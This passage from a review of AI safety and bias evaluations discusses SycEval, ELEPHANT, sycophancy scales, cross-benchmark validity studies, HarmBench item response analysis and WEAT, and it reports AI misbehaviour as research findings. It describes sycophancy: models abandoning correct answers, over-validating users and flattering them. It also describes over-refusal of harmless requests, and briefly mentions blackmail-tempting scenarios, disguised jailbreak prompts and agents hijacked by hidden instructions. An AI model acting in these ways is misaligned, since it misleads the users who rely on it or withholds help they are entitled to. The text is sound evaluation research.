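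The other fault is that scores can depend on where the prompt places an instruction unrelated to the disagreement. Benchmarks often tell the model to reply in a fixed format so that a program can grade it. On 36 questions that two models both answered correctly, Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's challenge to the original question. One model then gave way 19 percentage points more often and the other 7.8 points less often, though the instruction's wording also changed slightly. When they moved SycEval's own instruction without rewording it, one model gave way 5.1 points less often and another showed no change. The placement of the instruction could therefore change which of two models scores better.

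They advise designers to check whether every challenge suggests a specific answer and where the instructions are placed, and to report the two directions of change separately. The audit covered a single benchmark and no leading commercial models, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The models gave way at every strength of challenge, so the audit doesn't cast doubt on whether the behaviour exists. But if an added phrase can change the rate by tens of points, an estimate of how often models mislead real users has to be based on how real users object.

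### ELEPHANT and the user's self-image

Most people who ask for advice never state a claim that anyone could check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, test for what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. They look at whether a reply validates the user's feelings, whether it is vague where it could give clear guidance, and whether it accepts the way the user has framed the problem. For each of these, GPT-4o labels a reply 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average difference between the model's labels and those for human replies to the same posts:

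*S = average of (s_model − s_human)*

On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in an average of 72 percent of replies, compared with 22 percent for people, a difference that gives a score of 0.50. Models avoided direct guidance in 84 percent of replies, compared with 21 percent for people. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and models again protected the writer far more than people did. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 percent of the time.

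Because the score is a difference between two averages, it doesn't show which users the model affirms. Suppose that, out of 100 writers, people validate 20 who have good reason to be upset, while a model validates 20 others who behaved badly. The model scores zero, which is supposed to mean that it affirms users no more than people do.

The score also depends on the baseline. Cheng and colleagues had no human replies for 3,777 statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, so they assumed that accepting half of them would be normal. Models accepted 86 percent, which gave a score of 0.36. If the ideal is to accept none, the score is 0.86. They leave the choice of baseline to the reader and acknowledge that validation may comfort one person and mislead another. Many of the human judgements came from Reddit users, who aren't a neutral standard either.

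ELEPHANT's measure of moral sycophancy avoids most of this. It uses 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the writer. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's side, and the tested model judged whether the narrator of each version was in the wrong. The score is the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides. It averaged 48 percent, ranging from 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model. A model can score well with any moral view, as long as it applies that view consistently. However, a model that blamed everybody would score zero, the best possible score. The scores would also be too high if some retellings made the offender look innocent.

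Gemini was the least sycophantic model overall on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval. The two tests probably measure different behaviours, as both Ye and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues infer from this reversal, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The tests used different versions of Gemini, and Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval only because that test also counted corrected mistakes. If SycEval had counted only regressive changes, where a model gives up a right answer, Gemini would have been the least sycophantic on both tests. Claude and ChatGPT do change places, since Claude gave up right answers more often than ChatGPT on SycEval but scored lower than GPT-4o on every ELEPHANT measure, but three models are too few to show whether the two tests agree.

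### A scale for perceived sycophancy

Both benchmarks rely on researchers' ideas of what sycophancy looks like. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on ratings from people who had read a chatbot's conversation with someone else. The team started with 30 statements about the chatbot, drawn from research papers and five dictionaries. After 291 people rated how well each statement fitted, the team cut the list to 16. They cut it to eight after another 291 people gave ratings, and a third group of 295 confirmed the result.

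Rehani and colleagues sorted the statements into three groups using factor analysis, which finds items whose ratings rise and fall together. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning it. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic averaged 4.09 out of 5 in the second study and 3.94 in the third, while chatbots instructed to challenge the user averaged 2.70 and 2.92. So the scale responds to sycophancy, at least when the difference is large and deliberate.

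The more excited a chatbot seemed, the more raters trusted it and the more willing they were to use it. They trusted obsequious chatbots less, and uncritical agreement made almost no difference to their trust. The total sycophancy score also rose modestly with perceived empathy. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.24 in the two studies, which means one rating accounts for 10 and 6 percent of the variation in the other. These correlations came entirely from agreement and excitement, because obsequious chatbots didn't seem more empathetic. Training a model to lower its total score could therefore remove warmth that users value and leave the flattery in place.

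The team also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can do what human raters do. The automated raters did separate the two kinds of chatbot, but they gave very different scores where people's scores had been close. On excitement, people gave the sycophantic chatbots 3.93 and the others 3.51, whereas GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. A language model may form one overall impression and repeat it for every item. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports results that would also fit that explanation. Four language models filled in a different six-item sycophancy scale, and their answers had an internal consistency above 0.99, where 1 means that the items vary together perfectly. The scale's developers take this as a sign that the models interpreted the items consistently.

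Validation of this kind shows that people can rate how sycophantic a conversation looks and that their ratings are consistent with one another. Rehani and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot, not what happened to its users, so their results don't show that anyone was harmed. The raters were also onlookers. As the team notes, flattery may be easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else, so the person receiving it might rate the same chatbot as less sycophantic.

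The findings on trust leave open whether a higher sycophancy score means more danger. If users distrust a grovelling chatbot, they may ignore its bad advice but follow the same advice from one that is merely enthusiastic.

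## Statistical studies of scores across many models

SycEval and ELEPHANT appeared to give conflicting results on which chatbots are sycophantic, but the comparison covered models from only three developers. With dozens of models, researchers can check whether tests meant to measure the same quality rank the models similarly. If two bias tests rank them very differently, either at least one is a poor measure of bias or their designers mean different things by "bias". In both cases, a better score on one test is weak evidence that a model has become less biased, and weaker evidence that it does less harm.

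### Two traits and two methods

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design for this check in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and tabulate the correlations between all the results. The table is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose a team measures models' honesty and fairness, each with multiple-choice questions and again with free-text answers graded by a language model. That makes four tests and six correlations, listed here with two sets of invented values:

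| Pair of tests | What they share | If the tests work | If format dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (choice), honesty (free text) | Trait | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fairness (choice), fairness (free text) | Trait | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Honesty (choice), fairness (choice) | Method | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Honesty (free text), fairness (free text) | Method | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Honesty (choice), fairness (free text) | Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 |
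| Fairness (choice), honesty (free text) | Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the tests work, scores on the two honesty tests correlate despite the different formats (convergent validity), and they correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the fairness tests (discriminant validity). In the last column, a model's honesty score depends mostly on how well it handles the format. Someone who saw only the two multiple-choice tests, whose scores have a correlation of 0.7, might conclude that honest models are also fair.

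### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea to existing benchmarks. Nobody had designed those benchmarks as a matrix, so the researchers grouped them by what each one is supposed to measure. Seventeen of the 56 benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 test safety concepts such as bias, refusal and privacy. The researchers ran 53 models on them and then dropped eight benchmarks. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones, and the other four mostly measured whether a model followed the required answer format.

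On the remaining 48, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs for refusal and for safety detection (recognising unsafe text). A negative correlation between two bias benchmarks means that models that look less biased on one tend to look more biased on the other. Among capability benchmarks, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as well as with one another, so the two labels may refer to the same thing.

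The team also compared individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models, one that gave each AI model a single trait and one that gave it a separate trait for each benchmark. They then checked which predicted withheld answers better, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure. For benchmarks with the same label, separate traits raised the AUC by 0.012 in capability pairs and 0.032 in safety pairs. Both gains are small but fit the pattern in the rankings.

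When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, the gap in agreement between capability and safety was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so old, weak models don't explain the result.

### Agreement because of format

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because the benchmarks use the same format. Desai and colleagues tested this on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, with three formats: multiple choice, free text matched against a fixed answer, and free text graded by a language model. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Sharing a format was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

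With the formats reduced to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. But in this sample, language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and no others, so a regression can't easily show whether those benchmarks agree because of their format or because they are all about refusal. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. That supports the explanation by format, but it is only one benchmark.

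The bias benchmarks provide better evidence, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. If models had a general tendency to be biased, a gender score from one benchmark would predict the gender score from another, but it mostly didn't. A company that reports less gender bias may therefore have found only that its model handles one kind of question better.

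### What BBQ accuracy measures

One item in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, begins "Maria and John often go to the gym together". The model must choose who is strong from John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just have failed to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer. Improving a model's reasoning can therefore raise its accuracy on such items even if the model stereotypes people as much as before in other settings.

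To see which explanation fits better, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic:

*average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks*

Here *ρ* is the rank correlation with BBQ accuracy, and the bars mean its sign is ignored. The result was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias. BBQ also produces a separate bias score, but developers report it less often. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

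Another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age and education. It then measures how much the rate of "yes" predictions differs between groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may produce larger differences and so score as less fair, which means a developer could improve the score by making the model worse at estimating incomes. The test's relabelling statistic was 0.14 in favour of knowledge, and the correlation with knowledge was negative.

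### Refusal and over-refusal

Among the safety benchmarks, the distinction between refusal and over-refusal was well supported. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for turning down harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. With higher scores meaning better performance on both, the average correlation between the two kinds was −0.42. Using separate traits raised the AUC by 0.062 for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, compared with 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks.

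The two may still be opposite ends of a single tendency. The single-trait model that Desai and colleagues fitted can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions, so it would fit poorly even if general caution explained both. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a method that can, and found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal, fell at one end of a dimension and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, fell at the other. Correlations between the two ends ranged from −0.67 to −0.77.

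A better refusal score may therefore mean only that a model refuses more requests of every kind. Some of those refusals could do harm, for instance if a parent asks how many tablets are dangerous for a child and gets no answer.

### Item response theory

The statistical models in these comparisons come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. A count of passes treats all questions alike. If AI models refuse most blunt requests for harmful material but few long, disguised ones, the count doesn't show whether the disguised requests are harder tests of the same tendency or tests of a different one.

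Item response theory separates the two by predicting every answer from a property of the model and properties of the question:

*Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the strength of the trait in the model. The question's difficulty, *b*, is the value of *θ* at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly the chance of passing changes with *θ* near *b*. For a question with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, a model with *θ* = 0 passes 12 percent of the time, one with *θ* = 1 passes 50 percent, and one with *θ* = 2 passes 88 percent. If *a* is only 0.5, the three figures are 38, 50 and 62 percent, so the question separates the models much less.

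Researchers fit *θ*, *a* and *b* to the observed passes and failures. To allow for several traits, they replace *a(θ − b)* with a sum of such terms, one for each trait. If a single trait drives all the answers, the extra traits should not help predict answers left out of the fitting.

### One score for several tendencies

Stewart and colleagues ran this test on results from Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard. They used HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 percent, because the leaderboard's other sets of harmful requests barely separated the models. The data covered 81 models and 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

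The researchers withheld a fifth of the answers, fitted the statistical models to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They compared predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss means better predictions. For each result, the last column gives the constant *p* that would produce the same log-loss.

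| Items | Traits | Log-loss | Equivalent *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 398 | One (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| All 398 | Three, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| All 398 | Seven, one per subject | 0.255 | 77% |
| Without copyright | One | 0.293 | 75% |
| Without copyright | Two, direct and scenario | 0.278 | 76% |

Using three traits worked better than using one in all five splits, mostly because the copyright trait was less closely related to the other two. The traits for direct requests and scenario requests had a correlation of 0.785, while copyright had a correlation of 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with scenario requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, rather than on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

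The case for dividing the remaining items is weaker. Without copyright, a second trait reduced the log-loss by only 0.015. The one-trait model in that comparison was also a poor one, with a log-loss of 0.470 on the full data, compared with 0.330 for a simpler one-trait model. The researchers chose it because it is a special case of the two-trait model, which makes the comparison cleaner, but a better one-trait model might have narrowed the gap. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found a single dominant dimension in MultiJail, another collection of harmful requests. A developer could therefore reasonably report one refusal score for most dangerous requests and a separate one for copyright.

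### Equal scores, different failures

A question is also suspect if two groups with the same ability answer it correctly at different rates. An arithmetic question about cricket scores may be easier for pupils who follow cricket than for others who are equally good at arithmetic. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar refusal ability performed differently on individual HarmBench items. The 21 OpenAI models had an average pass rate of 87 percent, and the 11 Anthropic models averaged 89 percent. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared the two developers on each item within each band. To decide which differences were too large to attribute to chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference. Thirteen of the 398 items showed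 differences that large, but only one did when they matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests.

Most likely, some models reached similar totals by doing better on one type of request and worse on another. A customer who cares about only one type could choose the wrong developer by relying on the total. But matching within a type can also hide real differences between developers, because the ability estimate uses the same items as the test. When the researchers matched by subject instead, two of the 67 cybercrime items still differed.

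The test doesn't detect differences in overall safety. Models available only through their developers passed 78 percent of items and models with downloadable weights passed 51 percent, yet no item crossed the threshold in that comparison. The downloadable models complied with more harmful requests, but there was nothing unexpected about which ones.

### How many kinds of safety?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then examined how many underlying factors would explain these abilities in the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation and three explained 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

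Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were closely correlated (0.89), which is good evidence that the two measure something similar and shows that safety benchmarks can agree. The factors for truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a model's low rate of compliance with dangerous requests is no reason to expect it to answer questions about drug doses accurately.

However, the three factors might partly reflect how the benchmarks grade answers. AdvBench tests refusal, as HarmBench does, but it fell into the contextual-harm group with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark of the eight that grades answers by searching for fixed strings of text. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal, but it grouped with TruthfulQA, and each uses a small trained scoring program. Large language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group. Grading the same answers in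 all three ways, following Campbell and Fiske's design, would show whether the grading method explains the factors.

### Safety scores and general capability

In an earlier study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores simply rise as models become more capable. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, combining its results on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. The score was the weighted sum that differed most between models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

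| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

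For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so TruthfulQA behaved like another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

Twenty-six models are enough to establish the strong correlations but not the weak ones. If the models were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from about 0.62 to 0.91 for TruthfulQA, but from about −0.66 to 0.02 for the BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer. Several of the models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger.

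A safety score that correlates with capability can still be relevant to harm. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users may be better off even if safety work didn't cause the improvement. But the correlation undermines the claim that a company's safety work produced the better score. Capability can also increase other dangers, as the result for biological weapons suggests, so as TruthfulQA scores rise, the damage a malicious user could do may rise too.

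Later work by Desai and colleagues partly supports this. They classed TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark from the start, and found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. But the average difference in correlation was only 0.04, and they counted any positive difference as support.

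Later evidence gives less support to the sycophancy result as a general rule. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions with and without a user who claims expertise and insists on a wrong answer. Small and old models gave in most often. GPT-5 adopted the wrong answer 4 percent of the time, GPT-4 80 percent and the small Qwen 2.5-1.5B 94 percent. Models may have improved since 2024, or the two tests may measure different things, because a model that can answer an exam question correctly has a basis for resisting the user that it lacks on a matter of opinion. Desai and colleagues provide some support for the second explanation. Their sample included newer models, and they still found strong negative correlations between capability and a group of tests that includes an opinion-based sycophancy test. That group also covers dangerous knowledge,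 so the finding is not specific to sycophancy.

### Small samples and agent benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge (correlation −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

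Scoring rules caused trouble too. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7 percent of them are. Its main score is F1, which rewards both correct alarms and few missed cases. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

*F1 = 2π / (1 + π)*

which is 0.69 here. That is higher than five of the 21 models scored, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

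AgentHarm rates a model as safer the less of a harmful task it completes, so a model may score well because it is incapable of the task rather than because it refuses. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models. It also labelled 96 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. On a third benchmark, it resisted hidden malicious instructions only 32 percent of the time, so a business that chose its agent by AgentHarm score alone would have picked one that attackers could easily hijack.

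### Four tests of sycophancy

Syco-bench has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, moves its opinion towards the user's, rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own, and plays along with delusions. The benchmark's website calls the relationships between the four scores "generally weak", and Celebi and colleagues report correlations below 0.3. At that level, a model's rank on one test accounts for less than a tenth of the variation on another.

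The website suggests two explanations: the tests may measure separate aspects of sycophancy, or some of them may not measure sycophancy at all. Correlations can't show which is right. Either way, a developer who trains a model to stop siding with users in arguments shouldn't assume that it will also stop encouraging delusions, which seems more dangerous.

### Composite scores

Safety may be a composite of different qualities, in which case its parts might not need to correlate. Desai and colleagues raise this as a limit of their own method. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up ratings for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby with a strong heartbeat and weak breathing doesn't prove the score wrong, because the score is meant to combine different signs.

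The objection works for Syco-bench, whose four tests may measure four separate habits. It works less well for two tests of gender bias that rank models differently, because tests of the same trait should agree even if that trait is unrelated to others. Gender bias may itself have several parts, but then the designers need to say which part each test covers. The objection also doesn't resolve the problem with BBQ accuracy, which is that it correlates too strongly with tests of something else.

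A composite also needs a reason for its weights. Copyright makes up a quarter of the HarmBench score because a quarter of the items concern copyright, but nobody has shown that copyright accounts for a quarter of the harm. On Borsboom's view of validity, such a total measures no attribute, because no single attribute causes it. It could still be useful, like the Apgar score, but that score is useful because babies with low totals are more likely to need urgent help or to die. Defending a safety score as a composite therefore requires similar evidence about outcomes.

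None of these studies has evidence of the harm that models actually caused. Wang and colleagues went furthest by comparing agent benchmarks with outside results, but those came from other tests: customer-service tasks, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, and harmful prompts disguised to get past safeguards. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) with results on the disguised prompts. The researchers treat this as agreement between two measures of compliance with harmful requests, and they describe their outside measures as stand-ins for real-world harm. Two such tests could agree perfectly regardless of how many people the models had harmed.

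The same statistical methods would work if someone added harm rates to the table of models and scores. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families. Even if each family counted as one independent model, 31 would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 between a score and the harm rate from no correlation. The harm rates would be much harder to collect.

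## Studies that compare bias scores with unequal outcomes

Bias researchers use unequal outcomes as a partial substitute for harm rates. They give a model a task, such as ranking job applicants, measure how unequally it treats different groups, and check whether its bias score predicted the inequality. This tests the score's predictive validity against something closer to harm than another benchmark. The earliest of these studies used a score based on associations between words.

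### The Word Embedding Association Test

Language software often represents a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues used this to build the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). To test for gender bias, a researcher might choose a set of male words *X*, a set of female words *Y*, a set of career words *A* and a set of family words *B*. Each male or female word *w* then gets an association score:

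*s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)*

The first mean covers all the words *a* in *A*, and the second all the words *b* in *B*. The result of the test is an effect size:

*d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together*

Here is an example with two words of each gender and invented similarities:

| Word | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | *s* |
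|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| man | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| woman | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The mean of *s* is 0.15 for the male words and −0.15 for the female words, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so *d* is 0.30/0.158, or 1.9. If *d* were zero, the male and female words would have the same average association. If every *s* were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size can therefore come from associations too weak to affect anything the software does.

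WEAT has other known weaknesses. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that WEAT is sensitive to how often words occur in the training text, and that two word lists with similar meanings sometimes give contradictory results. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

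### Word associations and errors in applications

Many researchers used WEAT to judge whether they had made embeddings less biased. They assumed that software built on those embeddings would treat people more equally. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but they knew of no earlier study that had confirmed the assumption.

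They tested the assumption in English and Spanish, using embeddings made with two common methods, word2vec and fastText. One application worked out which person a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The other detected hate speech on Twitter. The researchers made the embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the mix of sentences in the training text or by adjusting the finished embeddings. After each change, they ran WEAT again and measured the application's bias.

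They defined application bias as a difference between groups in precision or recall. For hate speech, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the software flags. If recall is lower for tweets about women, more abuse of women gets through. They made 32 comparisons, one for each combination of task, word list, embedding method and outcome, based on hundreds of trained models.

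| Task | Relationship between WEAT and application bias |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech about women or men, English | None overall; for recall, positive when the researchers adjusted the embeddings and negative when they changed the training text |
| Hate speech about women, Spanish | No positive correlation; a moderate negative one for precision with fastText |
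| Hate speech about migrants, Spanish | Positive only for recall with fastText and changed training text, which may be noise; negative for precision with word2vec |

WEAT scores were most likely to correlate with results on the pronoun task, because both tests use stereotypes about occupations, but even there the correlation depended on the embedding method. Lowering a WEAT score would therefore have given a developer little reason to expect fairer hate-speech detection.

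Faulty outcome measures could explain some of the weak correlations. The pronoun test was WinoBias, and the audit by Blodgett and colleagues found faults in more than half of its items. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation:

*observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)*

If the true correlation were 0.8 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.4. But random error doesn't systematically make a positive correlation negative, so it can't easily explain the Spanish results. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) also addressed this objection. They compared the two kinds of measure across 19 newer language models, whose embeddings change with the surrounding sentence. Even after they corrected for noisy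 test data and for mismatches in what the measures covered, the two kinds didn't necessarily correlate.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to employment, predicting people's occupations from their biographies. The outcome was the difference between men and women in how often the model identified the right occupation. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with this difference, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. The paper concludes that existing measures don't correlate with unfair allocation, but this is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It recommends the WEAT variant because of that strong correlation, and with only five models, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

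Delobelle and colleagues provide better evidence that the scores are fragile. To get a word's embedding from a newer model, researchers put the word into a supposedly neutral sentence. The scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, although the two sentences contain the same words.

Van der Wal and colleagues accept most of this criticism but still want measures of bias inside models. A language model has far more uses than anyone can test, and someone who knows why it translates "nurse" into a feminine form may be able to predict what it will do elsewhere. This is a good reason to develop such measures, but it doesn't justify using one as evidence of fair treatment before its predictions have been tested, which van der Wal and colleagues say is necessary.

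### Average scores and scarce places

Unfair allocation has long motivated research on bias, but few researchers have measured it. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) cites a review of 30 papers that mention such harm as a motivation. Only four of them proposed a way to measure or reduce it, and all four studied occupation classification rather than a real allocation problem.

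The usual way to test a hiring model for bias is to compare the average scores it gives to different groups. Averages can miss the inequality entirely when places are scarce. Suppose five people from each of two groups apply for two jobs, and a model gives them these invented scores:

| Group | Scores | Mean | Selected for 2 places | Selected for 7 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3, 3, 1 | 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
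| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The average gap is zero, but group A takes both jobs. If there were seven jobs, everyone in group B would get one and three people in group A would not. The same scores can favour either group depending on the number of jobs, so a bias score that ignores that number cannot always show which group is favoured.

Another common approach measures the distance between the two distributions of scores. Earth mover's distance is how much scores would have to change, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, here (4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 4)/5, or 3.2. It shows that the groups differ but not which group gets the jobs.

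Cyberey and colleagues tested how much this matters with ten language models and two simulated selection tasks. In the first, models judged whether a résumé suited one of four jobs, such as financial analyst. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write six résumés of varying quality for each job, then added names typical of eight groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each pool had one applicant from each group, and those with the highest probability of a "yes" from the model were selected. In the second task, models graded English essays by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries or territories, and the essays with the highest grades were selected.

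The researchers calculated bias scores for each group relative to white men or native speakers, then simulated 1,800 rounds of hiring and 1,200 rounds of essay selection. They measured the gap in selection rates between groups (demographic parity) and the same gap among qualified candidates only (equality of opportunity). The table gives the correlations between bias scores and these gaps. An asterisk marks correlations that could be due to chance (*p* above 0.01).

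| Bias score | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13* | −0.02* | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19* |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the gap between groups' average scores was almost useless for predicting unequal outcomes, whether there was one place to fill or as many as five. The gap worked much better for essays, and Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the distributions explains the difference. Essay scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while most résumé scores were bunched near the top, with a few far below. Those few low scores can shift a group's average without changing who gets the job, which depends on tiny differences at the top that barely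 affect the average.

The best predictor was the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other:

*RB = share of pairs that A wins − share of pairs that B wins*

*RB* depends only on the order of the candidates, so a few extreme scores can't distort it. But it also fails in the two-job example. The two applicants with a 9 win 10 of the 25 pairs for group A, and group B wins the other 15, so *RB* is 0.40 − 0.60, or −0.20. That suggests an advantage for group B, even though it gets neither job. *RB* fails here because it gives all pairs equal weight, when only the top of the ranking matters if places are few. Its success in the study therefore shows that the ten models rarely produced scores like these, but another model might produce them more often.

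An employer that knows how many places there are can simulate the selection and count who gets in, so it doesn't need any of these scores. A summary score is more useful to a developer who doesn't know how customers will use the model, and the rank-biserial correlation is clearly better for this than the average gap. An auditor who chose between models by their average gap would often have picked one with larger inequality in hiring. Knowing a model's size doesn't replace testing it. In the ranking that Cyberey and colleagues published in 2025, Llama 3 70B had the smallest selection gaps, but a 3-billion-parameter model came second and Llama 2 13B came ninth.

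The essay results are harder to interpret as evidence about unfairness. The résumé task used the same résumés for every group, so a gap between groups comes from the names. In the essay task, native speakers may really write better English essays, so a gap in selection rates could reflect accurate grading. The correlations for qualified writers are therefore more informative, and they are lower for the three common scores.

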